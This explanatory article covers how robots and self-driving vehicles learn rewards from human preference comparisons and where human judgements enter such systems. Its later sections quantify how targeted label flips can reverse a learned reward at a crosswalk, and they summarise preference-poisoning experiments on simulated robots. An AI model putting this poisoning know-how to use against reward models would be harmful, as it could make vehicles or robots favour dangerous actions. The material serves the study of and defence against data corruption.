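# Corrupted Human Preference Data in Robot and Vehicle Reward Learning

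## How a machine learns a reward from human comparisons

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot or vehicle what counts as good behaviour by asking people to compare examples. A person watches two possible motions and picks the better one. After hundreds or thousands of these answers, a program fits a scoring function to them, and the machine then learns to act, or chooses among plans, to get a high score. Engineers use this method when nobody can write down a satisfactory formula for the behaviour they want. The machine's behaviour therefore depends on people's answers, including any careless, biased or dishonest ones.

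Each motion is a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions, such as a car's planned path over the next five seconds. The people who compare trajectories are *raters*, and each recorded judgement is a *preference label*. The scoring function fitted to these labels is the *reward model*, and the part of the system that chooses actions is the *policy*.

### Why engineers learn a reward instead of writing one

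Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. After each step the policy receives a reward, a number that somebody has to supply, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward.

When a delivery truck has stopped half in the lane ahead, a competent driver edges left, passes it and moves back. The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), a widely used formula for grading planned paths, gives a car zero for lane keeping if it sits more than half a metre from the lane centre for more than two seconds. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a scene where EPDMS ranked a brief leftward nudge that kept a safe gap below a needlessly slow plan that stayed in lane. On the paper's 1,166 test pairs, EPDMS picked the same winner as a human expert only 41% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, though the researchers had looked for scenes where the formula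 struggles.

Hand-written driving rewards have a poor record, although an engineer could keep adding exceptions for stopped trucks, roadworks and cyclists. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) computed totals for nine published reward functions, and seven gave a higher total to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. None penalised collisions heavily enough to require safer driving than that of a drunk American teenager. (One of the nine was for a racing game, so it is unfair to hold it to real-world standards.) A driving reward has to combine progress, the law, comfort, wear and the interests of everyone nearby into a single number, and all eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned theirs by trial and error.

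It is also hard to write a reward for a robot arm by hand. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (2021) gives the example of an arm that picks up a cup of water, moves it across a table and hands it to a person. A reward for closing the distance between cup and hand ignores spilling. Even with an added penalty for tilt, the arm may still swing the cup fast towards someone's face. But almost anyone can watch two handovers and pick the better one.

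A serious counterargument is that AI models can now write the reward formula. According to *RDA* (2026), systems in which a language model proposes reward code, trains on it and revises it match or beat experts' rewards on standard walking and manipulation tasks. That weakens the case for human comparisons wherever success is easy to measure. The approach helps less with handing over a cup considerately, because the search still needs a way to tell good candidates from bad ones, and nobody has a measure of a considerate handover.

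### The loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the standard procedure. Most later methods still follow it closely, according to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026).

The process begins when the policy acts, in simulation or on hardware, and produces trajectories. At first the policy is random, and the robot's movements are mostly aimless. Software cuts the trajectories into clips, which were one to two seconds long in the 2017 experiments, and chooses pairs for a person to compare. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and chose the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. This shortcut helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

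A rater then watches both clips and answers left, right, tie or can't tell. The contractors in 2017 had a one- or two-sentence task description and took three to five seconds per answer. For a simulated arm reaching towards a target, they were told to rank a clip in which the arm stayed at a middling distance above one in which it was near for part of the time and far for the rest. Whoever wrote the instructions chose that rule, and a different rule would have produced a different reward.

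Next, a program fits the reward model to all the labels so far. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on the reward model's scores as though they were the true reward. (A system can also skip this step and use the scores to pick among ready-made plans.)

After that, raters label fresh clips from the improved policy, and the cycle repeats because a better policy reaches situations that the early labels didn't cover. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies went on forever.

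The procedure needs few labels. With about 700, it nearly matched training on the true reward across eight simulated robot tasks, and with 900, gathered in under an hour, it taught a one-legged robot to do backflips. One person can supply that many in a morning, so one person's misunderstanding can affect the whole dataset.

### The formula and one worked comparison

To fit the reward model, engineers need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which resembles the Elo system for ranking chess players:

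$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are two clips, $e$ is the constant 2.718…, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the predicted probability that a rater prefers $A$. The reward model gives each time step $t$ a score $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ is the action. $R(A)$ is the sum of these scores over clip $A$, and $R(B)$ is the same sum for $B$.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the observed labels become as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the negative log-likelihood:

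$$L = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)\in D} \left[\, \mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A) \,\right]$$

$L$ is the loss, $D$ is the set of labelled pairs, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The vector $\mu = (\mu_A, \mu_B)$ encodes the label: (1, 0) if the rater chose $A$, (0, 1) if the rater chose $B$, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. $D$ excludes pairs marked "can't tell".

In the stopped-truck example, the car edges past in clip $A$, and the current reward model scores the clip's four time steps 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so $R(A)$ = 2.0. In clip $B$ the car brakes and waits, and the scores total 0.5. The formula gives $P(A \succ B)$ = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) ≈ 0.82. If the rater chose $A$, this pair adds −ln 0.82 ≈ 0.20 to the loss. If the database holds the opposite label, whether by mistake or deliberately, the same pair adds −ln 0.18 ≈ 1.70.

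The slope of the loss measures how strongly a label changes the gap between the two scores. The slope is 0.18 for the correct label, which widens the gap, and 0.82 for the reversed label, which narrows it about four and a half times as strongly. A wrong label therefore has the most effect where the reward model was confidently right. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. That assumption fits accidental errors, but not raters who all err in the same direction.

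The formula's predictions depend only on the gap between the two total scores, so adding 100 to both leaves every prediction the same. A learned reward therefore has no natural zero and no level that means "safe". If a rater compares two dangerous manoeuvres, the label records which was less bad, but not that both were dangerous.

### Other kinds of human feedback

Pairwise comparison is one of several ways to get a person's judgement. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, and the choice carries information about what the person values. Kinds of feedback differ in what the set contains and whether the person saw it.

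With a numerical rating, the rater watches one trajectory and gives it a score. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot evaluation, describes a variant called reward sketching, in which the rater draws a curve from 0 to 1 along the video to mark progress. Engineers can turn ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated trajectory as the preferred one. But Christiano and colleagues found that people score trajectories less consistently than they compare pairs. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) also points out that progress is easy to mark on a successful attempt but ill-defined on a failed one. For example, if an arm lifts a cup, drops it and picks it up again, it is unclear how much progress it has made.

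A demonstration is a recording of someone doing the task, and it implicitly compares the trajectory they chose with every other one they could have produced. Engineers can train a policy to copy the recordings or use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that would explain them. Both methods assume that what people do shows what they want, which is doubtful for driving. The 2018 study *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* found that people believed they wanted a car with their own driving style but preferred a more defensive one. They were also poor at recognising their own style.

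In an intervention, a supervisor takes over while the machine is acting. The takeover implies that the machine was about to do something worse, but nobody sees what it would have done. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore distinguishes interventions from corrections made afterwards, when the original trajectory is available for comparison. Researchers increasingly convert interventions into comparisons too. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) pairs behaviour from before a takeover with behaviour from after it, and neither has to be ideal.

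Some preference labels do not come from people. Song and colleagues had an expert label their test pairs by hand, but for most of the 4,564 training pairs they assumed that the human driver's trajectory was better, and for the rest they asked the AI model GPT-5. On the hand-labelled pairs, the assumption was wrong in 55 of 663 cases, and GPT-5 agreed with the expert on 82%. If the training pairs resemble the test pairs, roughly one training label in eight contradicts what the expert would have chosen. AI labels can also depend on the order in which the two trajectories are presented. Swapping the order changed even their best model's choice on 18% of pairs.

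### Training a policy or ranking plans on board

The 2017 procedure uses the reward model only to train the policy, and the finished robot runs the policy alone. In other systems, the machine keeps the reward model and uses it to score candidate plans during operation.

Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, built an on-board planner at the self-driving company Motional and drove it for more than 500 miles around Las Vegas. A search algorithm proposes a set of plausible trajectories, and a scorer trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving selects the most human-like one. The scorer's training formula is the Bradley–Terry fraction with more than two terms in the denominator. The labels come from demonstrations, since the "winner" is the collision-free candidate closest to the expert's actual path.

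The effect of a bad label depends on whether the reward model trains a policy or scores options on board the vehicle. During training, a policy makes a vast number of attempts, in which it can find whatever the reward model overrates. The policy keeps the resulting habits until someone retrains it, even if the reward model is repaired. An on-board scorer can only choose among the options it is given. Its mistakes affect driving immediately, but engineers can replace it, and a decent set of options limits the damage. Some preference labels can also be used without a reward model. *CHOP* (2026), in which people compared alternative paths for a mobile robot, tested both training a reward model on the labels and training the policy directly to imitate the preferred paths.

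### Three kinds of corruption

*Corrupted preference data* are labels that misstate the intended judgement. The simplest cause is random error, such as when a rater hits the wrong key or a clip is too short to follow. These errors don't consistently favour either option, so with enough labels they mostly shrink the differences in the learned reward. If one label in ten flips at random in the truck example, the share of raters recorded as choosing to pass falls from 82% to about 75%, and the fitted reward gap shrinks from 1.5 to 1.1, but passing still has the higher reward.

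Shared bias is different because collecting more labels only increases the reward model's confidence in a wrong answer. The bias can come from the raters, the instructions or what the video doesn't show. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor torques from their simulated robots because a person watching a video cannot see torque. On a physical arm, large torques would still wear out the joints or make the arm hit someone harder, but raters watching video would not mark it down for them.

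In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote a rulebook for 200 driving scenarios with unavoidable collisions, one version of which called for minimising casualties. They separately asked two students which of two trajectories was more ethically appropriate. The students tended to favour the car sacrificing its own occupants, and the trained policy departed from the casualty rule in about half the scenarios. Two students' choices don't show what people in general want, but they do illustrate how easily a quirk of a few raters can become part of the reward.

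*Poisoning* is the deliberate corruption of preference data. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who reverses some of the labels, called *label flips*, without changing the trajectories. The attacker might sign up as a rater, bribe one, or infect a rater's computer. A flipped label looks the same in the database as an honest mistake, but an attacker who can flip only a few labels can choose the pairs that most affect a particular behaviour.

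### Why nobody can simply check the answers

An auditor can check a suspicious label on a photograph of a road sign by looking at the sign, but there is no equivalent check for a preference. Wu and colleagues point out that a strange answer may come from an attacker or from a person with unusual tastes, and that even manual screening cannot reliably distinguish the two.

Careful people also disagree about driving. In *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three annotators listed the acceptable actions for each of 1,768 road scenes, and their lists matched exactly in 78.5% of the scenes. Agreement was lower for road hazards, where creeping ahead, steering round and stopping can all be defensible. In the DriveCritic pairs that differed only in how much progress the car made, the expert sided with the human driver 60% of the time. Song and colleagues, who had already removed the pairs that seemed too close to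 judge, call the ambiguity genuine. For *DriveJudge* (2026), Sun, Xie and colleagues reviewed the same dataset and discarded another quarter of the test pairs and a fifth of the training pairs. Many of these were choices between two safe and nearly equivalent trajectories, where anyone's forced answer is close to noise.

Agreement among raters does not show that their labels are correct either, since people with the same blind spot will agree. A label can be wrong only relative to an intended judgement, which the designers may never have specified. The two raters in the collision study went against the rulebook, but nobody had asked them to apply it; they answered the question on the screen. Whether their labels count as corrupted depends on whether the designers meant the car to follow the rulebook or the judgement that the question asked for.

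Some comparisons have a right answer. If one clip ends in a collision and the other in a parked car, any reasonable set of stakeholders will choose the parked car, and Knox and colleagues used that pair to test published rewards. Many other comparisons are less clear. If the car passes the truck with a metre to spare in one clip and half a metre in the other, a reversed label looks like somebody's opinion.

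## Finding where human judgements enter the system

An engineer deciding which labels to distrust should find out where each one came from, because a reversed label read on its own can look like a genuine opinion. The engineer can trace the labels by starting from an action and working backwards. A policy or an on-board scorer selected the action, engineers fitted that component to data, and each item of data records a choice by a person or by software standing in for one. For each choice, the engineer should record who judged, what they could see, what the judgement trains and what the developer hasn't disclosed.

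A search for human judgements has to cover more than the preference labels. People also choose the clips, write the instructions, decide when a recording ends and pick the drivers whose driving counts as expert. Each of these choices helps determine which of two trajectories counts as better.

### What driving companies disclose

The American company Aurora runs self-driving trucks whose software, like Motional's planner, proposes plans and picks the best-ranked one. It does so many times per second. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, a post on the company's blog, explains that Aurora learns the ranking from expert driving by inverse reinforcement learning. Where no expert has driven the situation, or where the driving shows too little, annotators label virtual tests instead. (Engineers also write some rules by hand, such as staying on the roadway.)

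Bagnell does not say what form those labels take. The post recounts how researchers first learned rewards from choices between two options, and a companion piece, Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, lists preference learning among the techniques that Aurora has long used on the road. Neither post says that the ranker learns from pairs of plans, so the labels could be comparisons, scores or corrected paths.

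The annotation process matters as much as the form of the label. In the system Aurora built, an offline version of the driving software, with access to what happened next in the recording, writes a first answer and human experts check it. Automated consistency checks then flag possible errors. This saves labour, but reviewers may accept a plausible first answer that is wrong, and consistency checks can't catch a mistake that the software makes every time. An assessor would want to know how often reviewers overrule the software, but Bagnell gives no figure. In a more recent job advertisement, *Machine Learning Engineering TL, Behavior Planning* (2026), Aurora says it trains on-board planning models with imitation and reinforcement learning, but doesn't say who or what supplies the reward.

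Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has described its training loop in more detail. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a post from December 2025, the driving software learns by reinforcement learning in simulation, and a learned model called the Critic helps to run the loop. The Critic also examines recordings from the road and flags poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives for the flagged moments, trains on them and uses the Critic again to verify the fix. If the Critic has a blind spot, for example about passing cyclists too closely, it could miss the fault on the road and miss it again in the check. (The company has other safeguards, including a separate layer that checks plans on board.)

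The public enters this loop at one point. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, mentions that feedback from riders and communities, alongside the Critic, helps highlight behaviour to improve. Labelling software sorts the relevant recordings, and Waymo retrains its models, so a complaint can influence which recordings the company works on. Waymo does not say that a rider's rating ever becomes a training target, and these posts do not show that it trains on pairwise preferences.

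The people behind the Critic are harder to identify. Waymo tuned it to catch everything from traffic violations to uncomfortable braking, so someone must have decided what counts as uncomfortable. The company doesn't say who decided or which labels the Critic learned from. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of good manual driving, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage, so the human judgement in the system probably now comes less from drivers and more from the Critic's training.

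Statements from other developers are less specific. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote in October 2025 that the company's network learns subtle value judgements from examples of real driving, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Human judgement would then enter the system through every Tesla driver whose recordings are used in training. In China, Li Auto trained an earlier system to imitate human driving, preferably that of experienced drivers, according to 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches*. Its newer MindVLA-o1 adds reinforcement learning in the company's own simulator, as Internet Info Agency (2026) reported. The British company Wayve asks applicants for experience with reinforcement learning, such as reward modelling or learning from human feedback, in its job advertisement *Machine Learning Engineer* (2025). The skills a company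 advertises for are weak evidence of what its cars run on. Nor does the use of reinforcement learning show that people rate the driving, since the reward could come from a formula, a learned critic or people's comparisons.

### One labelling process in detail

The best public source for a full account of how people label driving is a research dataset, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). *WOD-E2E* describes 4,021 segments that Waymo selected because something unusual happens in them, such as an animal on the road or a cyclist losing control. Raters scored possible trajectories for some of the segments. Their labels may differ from the ones behind Waymo's own Critic, but the process shows how many judgements come before the score.

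The first human judgement is which scenes to include in the data. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving logs, software flagged 0.1% of the distance as unusual, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that. Raters never see the scenes that the reviewers considered ordinary.

Next, a labeller chooses the critical moment. The labeller watches the whole video, works out the correct driving decision, and marks the earliest frame in which the event is visible. The instructions also call for a frame where the car has already begun to respond, which can conflict with choosing the earliest one. If the car reacted to a pedestrian a second late, the marked frame may come a second late too. The raters will then judge only what could happen from that frame on, even though reaction time is one of the things they are supposed to grade.

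A motion-prediction model then generates up to 64 trajectories, each five seconds long. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and takes a varied sample, usually fewer than 12. The labellers pick three trajectories from this sample. At least one must show good driving, and the other two should show different and possibly worse behaviour. The raters can only reward trajectories the model proposed, so if none of them stops before the crossing, they cannot record that stopping was best.

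The raters see much more than the car did. Their screen shows the camera images, the map, the marked positions of other road users and the candidate paths, and they can play the recording forward to see how each path would have met the traffic. This prevents careless answers but also gives them hindsight. Suppose a child runs towards the kerb and turns back at the last moment. A rater who knows the ending may give full marks to a car that never slowed down. The recorded traffic also responded to what the real car did, so it can't show how other drivers would have reacted to a different path.

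Each trajectory starts with 10 points. A rater deducts 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Deductions add up, and the rater may deduct more when several faults coincide.

Under this scoring, a path whose only fault is a near miss gets an 8, the same as a perfectly safe path that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. If an engineer turned the ratings into comparisons, the two would tie. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory, which the near miss exceeds by two points. Raters may well be harsher in practice, since a near miss usually also involves a late reaction, but the published scheme doesn't require them to be.

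Xu and colleagues describe the raters as trained experts. They do not report how many there were or how often they agreed, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap between a 7 and an 8 reflects a difference in the driving or in the raters. Developers have still used the scores both to test planners and to train them, as in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*.

### Takeovers and involuntary judgements

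A safety driver who grabs the wheel is also judging the car's driving, usually in less than a second. Companies have used such corrections for years. Wayve's first demonstration car learned to drive in a day with occasional corrections from a safety driver, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. More recently, *CoReVLA* (2025) collected takeovers from drivers in an immersive simulator and used them for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the preferences without a reward model. The method treats each takeover as proof that the car could not handle the situation, although some drivers take over because they are nervous.

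It is difficult to decide which moments a takeover should label. The mistake that made the takeover necessary came before the driver stepped in, but some methods learn only from what happens afterwards. Gao (2026), in work at the carmaker Xiaomi, criticises these methods because the resulting policies have thin safety margins.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, extend the label forwards instead. Their software predicts where the machine's proposed action $a_n$ will lead and draws the path on a screen. If the path ends in a crash or off the road, the person takes over with a different action, $a_h$. The software then assumes that the person would still prefer $a_h$ to $a_n$ in each of the next $L$ predicted states, and it stores one label for each:

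$$(\tilde s_1, a_h \succ a_n),\ (\tilde s_2, a_h \succ a_n),\ \dots,\ (\tilde s_L, a_h \succ a_n)$$

Here $\tilde s_i$ is the state the software predicts after $i$ more steps of $a_n$. With $L = 10$, one takeover produces ten preference labels on predicted states that never occurred.

The extra labels teach the policy about dangerous states without anyone entering them, and the method needed fewer demonstrations in simulated driving and robot-arm tasks. But the person chose $a_h$ for the present moment. If a car is drifting towards a parked truck, steering gently to the left is correct now but too little a second later, when only hard braking would work. Cai and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall depends both on the risky states left uncovered when $L$ is small and on the wrong actions attached to such states when $L$ is large.

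A mistaken takeover produces $L$ wrong labels that agree with one another, so they don't look like noise. The supervisor is also reacting to a forecast, and if the forecast wrongly shows a crash, even a careful supervisor will supply false labels. An attacker who could alter the display could therefore corrupt the labels without touching the database.

When a reward is learned from brain recordings, people supply judgements without deciding to. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, recorded electrical brain activity from people in a virtual-reality driving simulator while the car ahead braked without warning. They trained a network to predict from images of the road whether a scene would provoke a strong brain response, then penalised the driving policy for entering such scenes. They used data from 20 of 32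 recruits and excluded the rest for motion sickness or lack of engagement. They counted a response as strong if it exceeded 1.7 microvolts, a threshold that matched earlier research but was chosen because it split the data in half. The reward therefore depends on the researchers' choices of participants and threshold as well as on the brain responses.

### Five families of robot reward models

A household robot may face thousands of tasks, far too many for people to compare trajectories for each. Developers therefore train general reward models, which take a video of a robot and its instruction and return a score for almost any task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 such methods into five families by the question the output is meant to answer. Human judgement also enters each family at a different point.

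Outcome models estimate whether the robot has finished the task or is about to fail. SAFE, for example, computes a failure score from signals inside the robot's policy and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Human judgement enters when someone labels past attempts as successes or failures. The model can reject only the kinds of failure that its examples cover. If no training video shows a cup on the wrong shelf, the model may accept that placement as a success.

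Absolute progress models estimate how far along the task is, often on a scale from 0 to 1. Many learn from labels based on elapsed time, so the halfway point of a successful recording is labelled 0.5. Nobody has to mark progress by hand, but the labels depend on the operator who performed the task and on whoever judged it a success.

Relative models estimate which of two attempts, states or actions is better, commonly with the Bradley–Terry formula. What "better" means depends on how the pairs were labelled. In some datasets a person chose the better option, in others an AI model did, and in others the label favours the action closer to an expert's.

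Temporal value models predict the stage the robot has reached, the seconds until completion or the reward it can still expect. RynnValue predicts seconds, so two robots holding the same cup in the same place can get different labels if one operator worked more slowly. When an operator teaches a robot to be careful around people, the reward model may therefore learn that careful robots are further from finishing.

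Hybrid models combine several of these outputs. Each output needs a separate audit, because wrong success verdicts and wrong comparisons can come from different people.

A label based on elapsed time keeps rising even if the robot drops a cup and has to pick it up again. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on videos of real robots and found that moment-by-moment scores tracked how far the video had played more closely than the state of the task. None of the evaluators indicated when the camera had missed the view needed to judge the task.

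### Where the robot labels come from

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes labels that people make, labels that people and software make together, and fully automatic labels. The effect of human mistakes on the mixed kind is easy to underestimate. For example, a person might mark only the frames where the robot grasps and releases a cup, and software then fills in the progress between them. One misplaced mark shifts every label up to the next mark.

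Robometer, a hybrid model, relies mostly on automatic labels. Its developers, Liang and colleagues (a different Liang), assembled more than one million trajectories from 21 types of robot. The collection combines expert demonstrations from public robot datasets, videos of people doing chores, simulated runs and failed attempts.

Software, not people, compares these trajectories in pairs and labels the preferred one during training, using three rules. For two attempts at the same task, it chooses the successful or more complete one. For attempts at different tasks, it picks one of the two instructions and chooses the trajectory recorded for that instruction. Under the third rule, it runs part of a successful video backwards and chooses the forward version.

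The rules depend on human judgements about the data. If an operator files a fumbled attempt as an expert demonstration, the software will prefer it to every failed attempt it is compared with. If someone types the wrong instruction, the second rule will reward the wrong task. Someone also has to decide where the task ends in a recording, because operators sometimes let the camera run after the job is done. Robometer used ten trajectories from each source to work out where the task ended. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it means that ten videos can set the end point for many thousands.

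*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) is smaller, and its human judgements are easier to trace. It trained reward models on 45,072 examples, each a video with an instruction and a score from 1 to 5. The examples came from two sources, Open X-Embodiment and RoboArena. Open X-Embodiment pools about a million demonstrations from many laboratories. *RoboReward* took up to 1,200 from each constituent dataset and gave every one a 5, on the assumption that demonstrations succeed. RoboArena contains trials in which human evaluators set the tasks and scored the robots from 0 to 100, so its scores are direct human judgements and cover failures as well as successes.

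A model that has seen almost nothing but success can't learn to recognise failure, so the team created failures from the successful videos. They cut some videos short and used language models to write instructions that others didn't satisfy. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot might be paired with the instruction to put it on a shelf and given a low score. Another AI model checked these labels and discarded the dubious ones. People checked every example in the 2,831-item test set, but not in the training set.

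Without the invented failures, the smaller model's average error on the test set rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, since the test set contains invented failures of the same kind. The error hardly changed on the RoboArena trials, where failures happened naturally.

Lee and colleagues also compared how well a robot arm learned two tasks by reinforcement learning when the reward came from a person, who marked whether each attempt succeeded, and when it came from the larger RoboReward model. In 20 trials per task, the arm moved a toy monkey onto a towel 75% of the time after training with the person and 50% after training with the model. For opening a drawer, the figures were 90% and 80%. Because the person's judgement was the reward, one inattentive operator could have corrupted the whole training run.

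### When the rater wears the robot

Human judgements perhaps affect a machine's movement most directly in exoskeleton research. An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that moves the wearer's legs, and a gait that is comfortable for one person can feel wrong to another. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2020), Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues had people walk in the device, asked which gait they preferred and used the answers to choose the next gait to try. Wearers could also suggest improvements.

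A person wearing an exoskeleton can feel motor torques that a video doesn't show, and has good reason to answer honestly because they will have to walk with the next gait. But a preference for comfort doesn't measure the risk of falling, and tiredness or a loose strap could change the answer. An auditor should also ask who enters the answers into the computer, since a mistake there can reverse the label.

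### Entry points and their routes to an action

The table lists routes roughly from most to least direct. The second column is inferred from how each system works and lists people who could change the judgement by mistake or on purpose.

| Entry point | Who could alter it | How directly it reaches an action |
|---|---|---|
| Exoskeleton wearer's comparison | The wearer; whoever records the answer | Helps choose the next gait, on the same person |
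| Person's success verdict after each robot attempt (Lee and colleagues) | The operator | Serves as the reward; changes the policy during training |
| Takeover (Cai and colleagues) | The supervisor; anyone who controls the forecast display or the value of $L$ | Trains the policy without a reward model; one takeover makes several labels |
| Expert driving and labelled virtual tests (Bagnell) | Drivers; annotators and reviewers; developers of the software that drafts answers | Shapes the ranking that picks the truck's plan on the road |
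| Brain responses (Zhuang and colleagues) | Participants, involuntarily; researchers who set the threshold | Trains a predictor, which supplies part of the reward for a simulated car |
| Demonstrations, instructions and success flags (Robometer, RoboReward) | Robot operators; laboratories that publish datasets; anyone who edits the files | Trains a reward model, which may then train a policy or filter its data |
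| AI-written failure labels (RoboReward) | Prompt writers; suppliers of the AI models | Same route as demonstrations, with human checks only on the test set |
| WOD-E2E trajectory scores (Xu and colleagues) | Raters; labellers who choose the moment and the three candidates; developers of the trajectory generator | Reaches a policy only if a developer trains on the scores or uses them to select a planner |
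| Judgements behind Waymo's Critic | Undisclosed | Influences training in simulation and the choice of road recordings to fix |
| Rider and community feedback (Waymo) | Riders and residents, including an organised campaign | Helps select behaviour to improve; any effect on driving comes after retraining and validation |

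## Estimating how much corrupted data changes the reward

The effect of false labels on a learned reward depends on where they fall in the dataset. If four labels in every thousand are false at random, correct labels outnumber them in nearly every situation, and the reward can stay almost unchanged. An attacker can concentrate the same number of false labels on one dangerous situation and reverse the reward there.

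### A crosswalk, worked through

Suppose a dataset holds 100,000 preference labels, and 1,000 of them compare the same two motions at a crosswalk: the car yields to a pedestrian, or it drives on. Honest raters choose yielding 90% of the time, which gives 900 labels for yielding and 100 for driving on. If only these labels affect the two scores, the Bradley–Terry model sets the reward gap to the logarithm of the odds:

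$$R(\text{yield}) - R(\text{drive on}) = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.20$$

If an attacker flips 400 of the yielding labels, each side has 500 and the reward gap is zero. With one more flip, driving on gets the higher reward. Reversing the preference therefore takes just over 40% of this situation's labels, but only about 0.4% of the whole dataset.

More generally, if a share $p$ of honest labels favours the safe option and the situation makes up a share $w$ of the dataset, reversing the preference requires flipping just over $w(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$ of all the labels. Rare or contested situations therefore take fewer flipped labels to reverse. If 60% of raters had preferred yielding, flipping just over 0.1% of the dataset would have been enough.

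If the same 400 flips land at random, about four of them affect crosswalk comparisons. The recorded share for yielding falls from 90% to 89.7%, and the gap falls from 2.20 to about 2.16. In a dataset this large, random flips would have to hit more than half of all labels to reverse the preference, so the attacker would need roughly 125 times as many flips.

The gap also shrinks fastest at the start, and the first 100 targeted flips cut it from 2.20 to 1.39. This matters when engineers add hand-written terms to a learned reward. If driving on also earns a progress bonus of 1.0, about 170 flips are enough to give it the higher total reward. An attacker who can only add labels needs more labels than a flipping attacker needs flips, because each flip removes an honest label as well as adding a false one. Producing a tie would take 800 added labels.

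In small datasets, these percentages amount to only a few labels. Christiano and colleagues taught simulated robots with about 700 labels, and a situation that made up 1% of such a dataset would have seven. If six of them favour the safe option, three flips reverse the majority. Random errors can also reverse it without an attacker. Suppose each of the seven labels has a 90% chance of favouring the safe option before any flips, and each then has a 10% chance of being flipped. The majority would favour the wrong option about 2.3% of the time, or in about two of every hundred such situations.

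All of this assumes that the reward is fitted separately for the crosswalk. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every scene. Honest labels about cyclists or unmarked crossings may therefore raise the crosswalk reward again, and the attacker would then need more flips. False labels from similar scenes may also lower the crosswalk reward, which would help the attacker. Arithmetic isn't enough to determine which effect is larger.

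### Label flips against simulated robots

Wu and colleagues ran the main experiments on this question. Their attacker can flip up to a fixed number of labels, but cannot change the trajectories or add new comparisons. The best-informed attacker sees the entire dataset and knows the reward model's architecture, but not the random numbers that training starts from. Other attackers lack access to the architecture or to part of the data.

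The attacker tries either to promote a chosen trajectory, raising it above the others in the learned reward, or to demote one, lowering its reward. In a car, promotion might make a dangerous manoeuvre score well, and demotion might make an emergency stop score badly. Wu and colleagues chose the hardest targets, promoting the trajectory that a reward model trained on clean data scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest.

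Three of the control tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper is a one-legged robot, Walker is a two-legged robot, and Reacher is an arm that moves towards a target. A policy that chose random actions produced trajectories of 30 steps. The preferred trajectory in each pair was the one with the higher total true reward in the simulator, so no human ratings were needed. Each task had 1,250 pairs, and the researchers repeated every control experiment five times with fresh data.

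In Hopper, promotion succeeded more than 60% of the time with 5% of the labels flipped and about 90% of the time with 10% flipped. Reacher and Walker were more resistant, with promotion succeeding just over 50% of the time with 10% flipped.

Wu and colleagues measure the attacker's success as the probability that the promoted trajectory scores at least as high as a randomly drawn one. A 50% success rate therefore means that the worst trajectory has moved to about the middle of the ranking. The reward model is then badly wrong about that trajectory, but a policy searching for the highest score would still find better options.

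Demotion was somewhat easier. In Hopper it succeeded nearly every time with 1% of the labels flipped, or about a dozen labels at most. This is the most worrying control result for vehicles because a car usually has many acceptable ways to make progress but perhaps only one or two ways to avoid a collision, so an attacker may only need to demote a single good option.

The other control tasks were the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Qbert, in which the reward model takes images as input instead of exact positions and speeds. The attacks were markedly less successful than in MuJoCo, although the best one still approached a 50% success rate with 5% of the labels flipped. Simple attacks that required no knowledge of the reward model worked about as well as those that needed heavy computation. This makes the threat more realistic, because a bribed rater is unlikely to run an optimisation program.

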